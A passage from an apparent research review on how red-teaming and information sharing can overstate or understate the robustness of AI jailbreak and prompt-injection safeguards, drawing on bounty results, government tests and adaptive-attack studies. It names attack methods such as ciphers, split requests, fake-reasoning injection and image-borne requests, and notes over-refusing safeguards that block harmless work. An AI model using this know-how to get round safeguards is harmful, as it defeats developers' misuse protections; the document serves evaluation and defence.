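Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to find. None of them got all eight answers with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long "shadow deployment" on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the system scored requests without blocking them. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower. The system cost over 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier.

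The figures are impressive, particularly for cost, but the evidence that each step improved robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, so finding one in the final system is weak evidence that it is harder to break. The three newer systems combined had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the oldest, which is better evidence that the redesign as a whole helped.

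The tests also changed between versions. Before testing the two-stage system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red teamers the old questions and rubrics to practise with, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Better prepared and better paid attackers should find more weaknesses, so the practice material and higher reward might hide some of the improvement. The new questions could have made the test easier or harder. The systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers argue that this matters little because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers.

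Red teamers found four attacks that got the oldest system in the table to answer all eight questions, in an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. The 2025 prototype had a similar architecture and withstood thousands of hours of red teaming, but it refused 44% of traffic, while this system refused 0.073%. Part of the prototype's strength probably came from refusing so much. The red teamers who broke this system had also had longer to study the design, and the questions were different, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

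No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable result from experts for the final system.

### Do repairs carry over to attacks nobody reported?

A developer can respond only to attacks it knows about, so much of a fix's value depends on whether it also stops other attacks. Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak strategies and three language models, each guarded by an input classifier. They adapted the defence using one successful example of each strategy, then measured how often new attacks succeeded.

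The best method retrained the input classifier on generated variants. It cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies, and by 93.6% when they used altered versions, such as a different cipher or added misspellings. The second result is encouraging, but it covers only unseen variants of six known strategies, not strategies for which the defence had no examples.

When the researchers only repeated the original examples in training, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across both kinds of test. With 1,000 attempts at generating variants per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. The retrained classifier refused few extra benign requests, though this may be partly because its benign training examples and the test for false refusals both came from WildChat.

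Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know about the repair method could design new strategies to get around it. Both fast repair and offline monitoring may come too late when a single answer can do serious harm.

Later tests of unfamiliar attacks have given very different results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on public benchmark prompts and on new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones, possibly because its training data included some of the public prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored lower on the public prompts, but its score fell by only 6.5 points on the new ones. A high score on known attacks was therefore a poor guide to which classifier would do well on new ones.

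*AdaptiveGuard* shows the difference between defending against a new attack and one the developer has seen. Existing classifiers blocked as few as 12% of attempts that used jailbreaks absent from their training. The researchers' own system learned to block all of them after a median of two updates using examples of the new attacks.

Attackers also change their methods over time, finding new attacks as developers block known ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled data and found that it got worse over the next nine months. Regular retraining let the detector keep up because the attacks changed slowly enough. In *RvB*, repeated repairs raised the share of attacks blocked in each new round, from 0% at first to only 45% by the end.

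The most favourable result comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that adjusts selected components inside the main model. One version was trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, not jailbreaks. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, almost the same as a version trained on three families of attack. It passed 98.5% of benign requests, but refused about 10% of requests in a separate test of over-refusal. The three families were well known, so the result doesn't show how the defence would fare against people who study it and adapt.

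These differences may arise because some defences learn to recognise the harmful request and others learn its disguise. A defence inside the main model may have an advantage, since the model has to interpret a disguised request in order to answer it. But no test can confirm that a defence will stop every disguise. The Google DeepMind paper cites the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who points out that searching for text that defeats a model is very hard, so it's unclear how anyone would rule out such text. On present evidence, a good repair usually stops the reported strategy and many close variants, but is much less dependable against a new strategy.

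### AISI's time to a universal jailbreak

The best-known public measurement of improvement over time comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares attacks on two leading AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked across biological misuse requests on the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute still broke both systems, as it had every other system it tested.

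The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, which suggests an older and a newer model from the same line. AISI gives its figure without naming the two systems or saying that they came from the same developer. If they came from different companies, some of the gap may have already existed between those companies.

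Even for a single developer, we can't credit the whole change to the exchange with red teamers. AISI lists several steps companies took over the period, including new safety training, additional monitoring of conversations, and finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. Some of these would have helped without any outside findings. The attack on the earlier system also used a publicly known jailbreak. A developer can learn about one from the internet, and blocking it could account for a good part of the increase from minutes to hours.

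Greater model capability is a less likely explanation for the gains. AISI compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attack and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. According to the summary in *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said in a talk for FAR.AI that the gains came from engineering investment. This investment is uneven. Davies reported that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that some very recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

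The attackers change as well. Davies notes that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, and AISI's staff have gained experience from attacking one system after another. With only the skills they had at the start, they might have needed more than seven hours on the later system. Isolating the effect of the exchange would require equally skilled attackers to test two versions of the same system, one repaired with the red team's findings and one without them. AISI's figure does not come from such a comparison.

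Expert hours may also become harder to interpret as programs do more of the searching for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

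## Why can a safeguard score better after an exchange without being much harder to break?

Suppose a red team attacks a safeguard, reports what worked, and attacks again after the defenders repair it. If fewer attacks succeed the second time, the safeguard may have become harder for everyone to break. But the score could improve just as much if the repair stopped little beyond this red team's favourite methods. Inflation is the gap between how robust the safeguard looks in the test and how robust it is against attackers in deployment.

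### An illustration with four attack families

Suppose a safeguard faces four families of attack, A, B, C and D. One family might disguise requests with a cipher, for example, and another might split them into pieces. Before the repair, an attempt from any family succeeds 40% of the time. The red team makes 50% of its attempts with A, 40% with B, 10% with C and none with D, while outsiders use all four equally. Both groups succeed 40% of the time at this stage, because every family works equally well.

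Most of the red team's findings come from A and B, so the developer trains the classifier on those. Attempts with A and B now succeed 2% of the time, while C and D still succeed 40% of the time. If the developer replays the old findings from A and B, 2% succeed. If the same red team returns with the same habits, its success rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.4 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%.

Outsiders, who make half of their attempts with C and D, succeed 21% of the time. The red team's success rate has fallen to about a seventh of what it was, but the outsiders' rate has only roughly halved. An attacker who has found C still needs 2.5 attempts on average and still has a better than 99% chance of succeeding within ten.

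Suppose the developer makes a broader repair that also cuts the success rates of C and D to 10%. The red team then succeeds 2.8% of the time and outsiders 6%. The attacker who has found C needs ten attempts on average.

| Attacks | Success before repair | After a repair that stops only A and B | After a repair that also weakens C and D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old findings from A and B, replayed | – | 2% | 2% |
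| Same red team, same habits | 40% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| Outsiders using all four families equally | 40% | 21% | 6% |
| An attacker who has found C | 40% | 40% | 10% |

In the replay, 2% of attacks succeed after either repair, although outsiders succeed more than three times as often after the narrow one. A developer who relied on the replay couldn't tell which repair it had made. The returning red team would distinguish the repairs slightly better, but in 100 attempts it would expect about six successes after the narrow repair and three after the broad one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

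### What determines the amount of inflation

The example follows a general rule. Let t be the share of the test's attempts that use families the repair missed, and w the share of outsiders' attempts that do. Let v be the success rate in the missed families and u the rate in the repaired ones. The test measures a success rate of tv + (1 − t)u, while outsiders achieve wv + (1 − w)u. Subtracting one from the other gives

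inflation = (w − t) × (v − u).

After the narrow repair, outsiders make 50% of their attempts in the missed families and the red team makes 10%, a difference of 40 percentage points. Success rates in the missed and repaired families differ by 38 points, so inflation is 0.4 × 38, or 15.2 points. After the broad repair, the shares of attempts are the same, but success rates differ by only 8 points, so inflation falls to 3.2 points. When there are more than two success rates, inflation is the sum of each family's success rate multiplied by its share of outsiders' attempts minus its share of the red team's.

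Inflation therefore depends on how much the test's mix of attacks differs from real attackers' mix, and on how well the repair generalises to unreported attacks. There is no inflation if the mixes match or if the repair works equally well on reported and unreported attacks. If the red team devotes more of its effort to the missed families than real attackers do, inflation is negative and the safeguard looks weaker than it is.

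A developer can count its own red team's attempts but can only estimate what outsiders will try. The repair can also change which attacks outsiders use. Once A and B stop working, they may move to C and D. If they all do, their success rate returns to 40% after the narrow repair, compared with 10% after the broad repair. The success rate in the missed families therefore matters most against persistent attackers, and replaying old findings doesn't measure it.

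### Five causes of inflation

Developers may grade a repair with the same attacks they used to make it. In its 2025 account of working with AISI, OpenAI says it made its monitoring more robust by "improving and measuring it against" a set of universal jailbreaks AISI had found. In such a test, every attack belongs to a family the developer has already worked on, so t is zero. AISI also kept looking for new attacks, so this test wasn't OpenAI's only evidence.

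Prompt injection is a related case, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that somebody else's model will read. Defences against it aren't misuse safeguards, but developers improve both by training on attacks. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports a harder test, using whole scenarios and classes of attack that the researchers kept out of training. Robustness on these rose to just over 50%, which shows real generalisation but is well below the 96.23% that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives for GPT-5.6 Sol on automated tests of indirect prompt injection. Part of the difference is probably that the held-out attacks were harder, because the researchers chose those classes from attacks that had previously succeeded.

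Returning attackers can also inflate the score. People tend to use the methods they are good at, and the defender has already shaped its repair around what those methods found. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations, with which it says it has longstanding relationships. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI regards the testers' experience as an advantage, because they know its policies and can refine their attacks from one launch to the next, and it may well be right. But it doesn't say how much of their effort went into methods they hadn't used before, which would help show how a newcomer might fare.

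Stopping early has a similar effect. If a developer ends the test once it has fixed the findings, the red team has little time to look for anything else. Suppose the red team in the illustration makes only 20 attempts after the narrow repair. The chance that none succeeds is 0.942 to the power of 20, or about 30%. The developer could then report a round with no successful attacks, although outsiders succeed with about one attempt in five.

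The defender may also learn the questions or the rubric that graders use. Suppose a red team has to extract answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. A developer who knows the questions may write training examples close to them, even without intending to cheat, and the resulting classifier may block those ten much more reliably than an eleventh. Here the "families" in the rule are harmful subjects, not methods of attack. If the developer knows that graders give points for particular facts, it may train the model to leave those facts out, and an answer may then score poorly while still being useful to an attacker. OpenAI itself supplied the harmful queries when AISI attacked its o3 model, which made it possible to fit the safeguards to those queries but doesn't show that this happened.

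Attackers may avoid areas they believe are closed. A red team with inside access may read that the developer has a strong defence against family D and reasonably spend its limited time elsewhere. If the developer is wrong about D, the test won't reveal it. A bounty paid per successful attack gives people the same reason to avoid D. But if the developer really has repaired A and B, red teamers who know this may move to C and D, which reduces inflation in the score.

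### When before-and-after figures measure the same thing

Chouldechova and colleagues liken attack success rates to survival rates in a medical trial. No one would judge a new treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. They say attack success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and are measured accurately.

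To meet the first requirement, a tester must specify the harmful goals, what counts as success, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. For a before-and-after comparison, these should be the same in both rounds. For example, if the red team receives the policy text only for the second round, a change in the score may come from that extra information.

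OpenAI's prompt-injection results for Astra show how hard it can be to compare two improvements. On OpenAI's automated tests, the failure rate per query fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On 1,810 attacks curated by Gray Swan, an outside testing company, the estimated attack success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. Gray Swan's figures allow 15 attempts per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, still only a 3.5-fold reduction, so the number of attempts probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The choice of attacks may explain it, since OpenAI trains its models against its own automated attacker, but Gray Swan's attacks may also simply be harder.

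Running the same prompts before and after a repair can exaggerate the improvement that real attackers would notice. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which the attacker builds using the system under test, from transfer attacks, which are built using a different system. A prompt that a red teamer developed by trial and error against the old safeguard is a direct attack on the old version but a transfer attack on the new one. The replay therefore tests only the old version against attacks tailored to it.

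The way old findings are selected can also exaggerate the improvement. Each attack was collected because it worked at least once, but a model's answers vary, so it may have worked partly by luck. Some of these attacks would fail if the developer reran them against the unrepaired version. A fair comparison therefore requires rerunning them on both versions, rather than assuming they would always succeed against the old one.

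Even with the same attacks and conditions, the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded may treat the two versions differently. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, both with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each but makes different kinds of mistakes, so it measures 60% for one and 46% for the other. If these were the same safeguard before and after a repair, the developer would see a 14-point improvement where there was none. This could happen in practice because a repair may change the way a model refuses. The researchers cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance but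 rarely made such mistakes with other models. They recommend checking the judge's accuracy separately for each system.

The test prompts may be a poor guide to harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test. They thought answering one of the ten would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A repair that made the model refuse all ten would improve its score while mostly making it less useful.

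A confidence interval doesn't remove these problems. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. That range covers the uncertainty from using only 150 prompts, assuming future prompts resemble them. Beyer and colleagues note that real-world prompts may not, and that the true uncertainty is probably much larger.

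### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI did not state in the announcement where the requests came from.

According to the system card, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, such as GPT-Red, that it had instructed to jailbreak GPT models. It tested the main model without the classifiers that protect the public product, so the figures describe only one layer of the safeguards. The 95% confidence intervals, 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra, are too far apart for chance to explain the difference.

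OpenAI says it expected lower scores from Sol and the older GPT-5.5 because the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models". The comparison may therefore be between direct attacks on an older model and transfer attacks on Astra. OpenAI doesn't specify which earlier models the attackers practised on, or whether it kept only the prompts that had worked. If Sol was among those models, its 59% score partly reflects attacks tailored to it, and Astra might score below 91.5% against attacks tailored to Astra.

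Half of the prompts came from a held-out attacker, one that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Including them is a sensible way to check whether the repair generalises, but OpenAI doesn't report separate scores for the two halves. Astra failed on 8.5% of all the cyber prompts, so even if every failure came from the held-out half, it refused 83% of that half. Sol's score on the same half could be anywhere from 18% to 100%, so we can't tell from the published figures how much Astra improved there.

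The same arithmetic gives a much clearer result for biology. On the prompts OpenAI classes as high-risk, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. Sol therefore refused at most 11.6% of the held-out half and Astra at least 94.6%, so the improvement against the held-out attacker was at least 83 percentage points. This is strong evidence that Astra's training generalised beyond the attackers that produced its training data, at least to another of OpenAI's automated attackers. It also makes a large improvement on the held-out cyber prompts more plausible, but doesn't establish one.

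OpenAI ran a second test with adaptive attackers in multi-turn conversations. It had held these attackers out of training too, and describes them as "quite different" from the ones it trained on. Astra again did better than earlier models. Because the attackers could adapt to Astra itself, this test avoids the main weakness of the fixed prompts.

A model can also improve its score by refusing more of everything. OpenAI warns of this for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model that refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 79.8% for the larger GPT-6 Sol. For Astra, OpenAI reports fewer unnecessary refusals overall but slightly more in biology. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of benign requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. Some of the gain in biology may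 come from greater caution, but these changes are too small to explain most of a rise from 5.8% to 97.3%.

OpenAI also tested the full system by replaying known jailbreaks and found no material regressions. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of established attacks produced qualifying results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also used new rounds of automated red teaming, with its latest internal attackers, to validate the improvements. According to the system card, these searches found additional jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits. OpenAI then added mitigations, which it says it is still testing against new and adapted attacks.

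The evidence is more credible because OpenAI searched for new attacks after the old ones failed. But OpenAI doesn't say how many new jailbreaks it found, how long each took, or how often attacks succeeded after the mitigations. It estimates that one portion of the work used 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a specialised chip), counting only the model under attack. Without a comparable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, we can't infer much from this about how much harder the full system became to break. Even with one, the comparison would be difficult, because OpenAI says its attackers now achieve more with the same amount of computing.

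None of this shows that OpenAI trained Astra on its test prompts. On the published evidence, Astra's own refusals are much more robust than Sol's against OpenAI's automated attackers, including some that were not used in Astra's training. It is unknown how much of the 32.5-point cyber improvement would remain against outsiders who study Astra.

### When outsiders try the same things

Still, fixing the attacks a red team finds does protect against outsiders who try the same things. In the illustration, outsiders who divided their attempts as the red team did would also succeed 5.8% of the time, so there would be no inflation. Even if they made 15% of their attempts with C and D, compared with the red team's 10%, inflation would be only 1.9 points.

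Many outsiders probably resemble the red team in this way. People with little skill copy published jailbreaks, and a red team is likely to find the easiest attacks first, as outsiders would. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one class of prompt injection, which plants fake reasoning for the model to follow, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6. Anyone who relied on that method will now usually fail with it, whether or not the fix stops other attacks.

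The illustration also leaves out the effort of finding a new method. An attacker who has C needs only 2.5 attempts, but may have spent weeks finding it. If A and B were the families most people could find on their own, closing them may stop most attackers even though C still works as well as before.

This reply is strongest for misuse by many people with little skill or patience, where each blocked attempt prevents some harm. It is weaker for the most serious misuse, where one capable group could cause a catastrophe and has reason to keep searching after the familiar attacks fail. It also depends on C remaining hard to find. If someone publishes a working version, outsiders may start using it within days, and their mix of attacks would then be less like the red team's.

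## How far have experiments found robustness to be overstated?

The four-family example in the previous section used invented numbers. Researchers have obtained real ones by using better methods to attack defences that had done well in their developers' tests. Most of these experiments keep the defence the same and change the attack. They show how much a weak test can overstate robustness, but they are only indirect evidence of what happens when attackers and defenders exchange information.

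### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

Much of the early work concerned programs that label pictures. An attacker alters a picture so that the program mislabels it, usually by using the gradient, which measures how each small change to the picture would affect the program's answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, so standard attacks failed even though pictures that fooled the program still existed. The researchers used new techniques to break six of these seven defences completely and one partially, while keeping to each original paper's assumptions about what an attacker could do.

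Adaptive attacks then became the expected way to test defences. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that attackers have to tune the attack to each defence. A developer's statement that it used adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless we know how skilled the attackers were and how hard they tried.

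### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose twelve recent defences that work in four different ways:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text around the user's request to keep the model on its task or make it refuse.
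- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate detector to block suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The researchers tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against the kind of request a misuse safeguard has to stop, and tested the other ten defenses against prompt injection.

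Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On harmful requests, they reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. They also reached 96% against MetaSecAlign, which had a reported rate of 2%, and broke StruQ in every case they tried.

The researchers' automated attackers used the defence's responses to revise their attempts. The researchers gave them a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. The results therefore can't be converted into the expert hours that developers report for universal jailbreaks. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, since an automated attacker can learn to fool the program that scores it.

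For seven of the defences, they also ran a fixed attack on the same benchmark, in which a model uses software tools to do office and travel tasks. The figures below show how often each attack succeeded and how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
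|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who ran only that test would have given even a useless defence a perfect score. The adaptive search showed that a few defences did help this model. Spotlighting, for instance, cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, although the researchers expect a larger search would get past it more often.

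PIGuard did best with Gemini, but Gemini completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Part of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from blocking legitimate work.

The experiment shows that a defence with a reported attack success rate near zero can still fail almost every time against a determined attacker. We can't infer from it how much a typical developer overstates robustness, because the twelve defences are not a random sample and most are single components rather than the full set of safeguards around a commercial chatbot.

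### Training on known attacks

The same experiment compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with MetaSecAlign, a version of it trained to resist standard prompt injections. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, a sevenfold reduction, but it cut the adaptive search's success rate only from 100% to 96%.

The training did slow the attacker down. Among tasks where the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. This gain is much smaller than the fixed test suggests.

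This only roughly models what happens after a red team reports a finding. MetaSecAlign's developers trained it on template attacks in a setting without tools, so the training also had to carry over to a different kind of task. A red team that explains why an attack worked might help a developer make a broader fix than training on templates allows.

Nasr and colleagues warn developers against training defences just to defeat the attacks used in the paper's evaluation. Resisting those attacks is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

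The researchers point to the same lesson from image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance failed against adaptive attackers. Generating new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training worked better, but it made the model robust only to the kinds of attack used. By analogy, repeated rounds of attack and repair should work better than handing over one batch of findings.

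### Human attackers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. A developer relying on the search alone would have counted the other nine as secure.

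This comparison exaggerates an individual human attacker's advantage over the search, because the human figure counts a success by any of up to several hundred people, whereas the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. A crowd is still a reasonable stand-in for the many outsiders who may attack a public chatbot, especially if those who succeed share their methods.

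The competition also shows that measured robustness depends on whether a tester counts the share of attacks that succeed or checks whether any attack succeeds. When MELON protected one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, but at least one participant still bypassed the defence. Participants didn't need inside access to find these weaknesses, since they didn't know which defence they faced or whether there was one.

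Knowing how the defence works can still help the attacker. When the MELON defence protected Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full details. This comparison varies what the attacker knows, so it doesn't show what would happen if the defender knew more about the attacker.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

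Newer models resist many old attacks well, so they look even more robust on fixed tests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) red-teamed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 using the same 7,826 harmful requests, attacking model, and panel of judges.

Fixed disguises, such as encodings and stock role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An adaptive search succeeded on 8.52% of requests on Opus 4.8 and 5.02% on Fable 5. On Opus 4.8, the search's success rate was about 50 times that of the fixed disguises.

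Part of that gap comes from how Franco counted attempts. Each request appeared in six fixed disguises, which counted as six attempts, while a whole search counted as one. If all 80 successes with fixed disguises on Opus 4.8 came from different requests, the disguises worked on 1.0% of requests. The search would still have done about eight times better.

Franco thinks safety training has largely removed the well-known weaknesses. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't include versions of these models without the training, so we don't know how many of the disguises would have worked on them. The experiment also doesn't separate attacks that red teamers had reported to Anthropic from unreported ones, so the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks can't be attributed to information sharing. Franco also left out production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, which would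 further reduce an attacker's success.

Some of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from replying less often. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56%, across the adaptive search and a simpler method that relies on persuasive rewording. When Franco counted only the searches that drew a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%. An empty reply stops an attacker, but every request in the test was harmful, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users would get one too.

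The judges also affected the measured success rates. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, the version of the study published in June, reported success rates of 11.5% and 6.1% for the adaptive search. Franco later replaced its three judges, one of which had confirmed nearly every apparent success, with a panel of five and required four to agree. The rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%, and the change of judges probably explains most of the drop.

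The revised study added a newer model, Fable 5.1, which did worse than Fable 5 in some areas. Persuasive rewording succeeded on 7.63% of requests, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5. But on child safety requests, the adaptive search's success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase, though a stronger attacker wouldn't explain the improvement in child safety. If the increase is real, a developer that relied on Fable 5's results would have overstated Fable 5.1's robustness.

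### Layers tested separately and together

A developer can also overstate robustness by testing each safeguard alone and estimating how they would perform together. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. They used the same 100 harmful requests for every safeguard and adapted the attacks to each one.

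Six of the seven safeguards were weak. When the researchers attacked these six separately on Vicuna, 47% of requests got past every one, and a developer might take that figure as an estimate for the six combined. When the researchers attacked the six together, 57% got through, so the separate tests overstated robustness by 10 percentage points. The strongest of the six let through 65% on its own. Adding the other five reduced this by 8 points, less than half the 18-point reduction that the separate tests suggested.

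The seventh safeguard was a guard model, a classifier that checks both prompts and responses. The full stack with the guard model let through about 2% of attacks, and the guard model alone let through 3%, but too few attacks succeeded to tell whether the other layers added anything. The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, which makes it impractical for a public chatbot.

The researchers then asked whether particular safeguards tend to miss the same requests. Failures overlapped a good deal, but no pair of safeguards clearly overlapped more than two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, which also tended to succeed on the same requests. Much of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered whatever the defence. The experiment couldn't identify a weakness shared by two safeguards, but this doesn't mean that safeguards fail independently.

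The guard model's result is more directly relevant to red teaming. The model let through 3% of requests when the attacker recombined stock phrases, but 19% when another language model rewrote the requests. The rewriting attack achieved this with far fewer attempts, a median of 24 per request compared with 720.

Between these tests, nobody repaired the guard model or gave its developers any findings. Changing the kind of attack was enough to raise the success rate sixfold. This makes tests run after findings are shared harder to interpret. If a new red team breaks a repaired safeguard more often than the old team does, the repair may have been too narrow, or the new team's methods may already have worked better before it. To tell which, a developer needs to know how well those methods worked before the repair.

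### Changing what the defence reads

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) varied the defender's information instead. The study put a text classifier in front of two open models and changed only the text the classifier read, keeping the same disguised requests and the same judge throughout.

The classifier blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests when it read the disguised prompt, as it would in deployment, and 98 when the researchers gave it the plain request behind the disguise. The attack success rate was 25% to 48% in the realistic test and 1% in the other. Giving the classifier the plain request therefore made the system look 24 to 47 percentage points more robust, although the attacks and the classifier were the same in both tests.

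No deployed classifier would have the plain text of the original request, but a tester could supply it by accident. Test software often stores that request with the disguised prompt, and may pass the wrong one to the defence. The researchers found this risk in other published test code, but found no published result that it had inflated.

The benefit of the extra information depended on how the defence used it. SemanticSmooth rewords the incoming prompt several times and chooses among the model's answers. Against one kind of disguise, it cut attack success from 57% to 2% or 3% whether or not the researchers gave it the plain request, because its protection came mainly from the rewording.

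The researchers also separated the classifier's refusals from the model's own, which showed that a system can score well even when its classifier contributes nothing. In one test, the harmful request arrived inside an image, which a text-only classifier can't read. The system still refused 91 of 100 requests, but all of those refusals came from the model. A classifier that could read images added only nine more. With another model that answered such requests more readily, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time behind text-only classifiers and 2% of the time behind the one that could read images.

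Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to varying how much the defender is told. But the extra information was the request the classifier had to judge, which it received during scoring. In an exchange with a red team, the developer learns about earlier attacks, repairs the safeguard and then faces new attacks. Peng and colleagues' repair experiment resembles this more closely, but its new attacks all came from six strategies the defender had already seen.

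These experiments show that weak tests can greatly overstate robustness, but they don't measure how much of the overstatement comes from information sharing between attackers and defenders. None of them gave two defenders different amounts of information about the same attacks and then had the same new attackers test both repaired defenses.

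## Does inside information make safeguards look weaker than they are?

Tests can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is. Suppose a developer shows its red team the classifier's scores and the design documents, and exempts the team from account bans, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did for government testers in 2025. The team finds a universal jailbreak in 20 hours. An equally skilled outsider, who sees only refusals and keeps losing accounts, might need 200 hours or might give up. If the developer treats the 20 hours as a forecast of how long outsiders would need, it will underestimate its safeguard, which means inflation is negative.

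### Why give testers more than attackers have?

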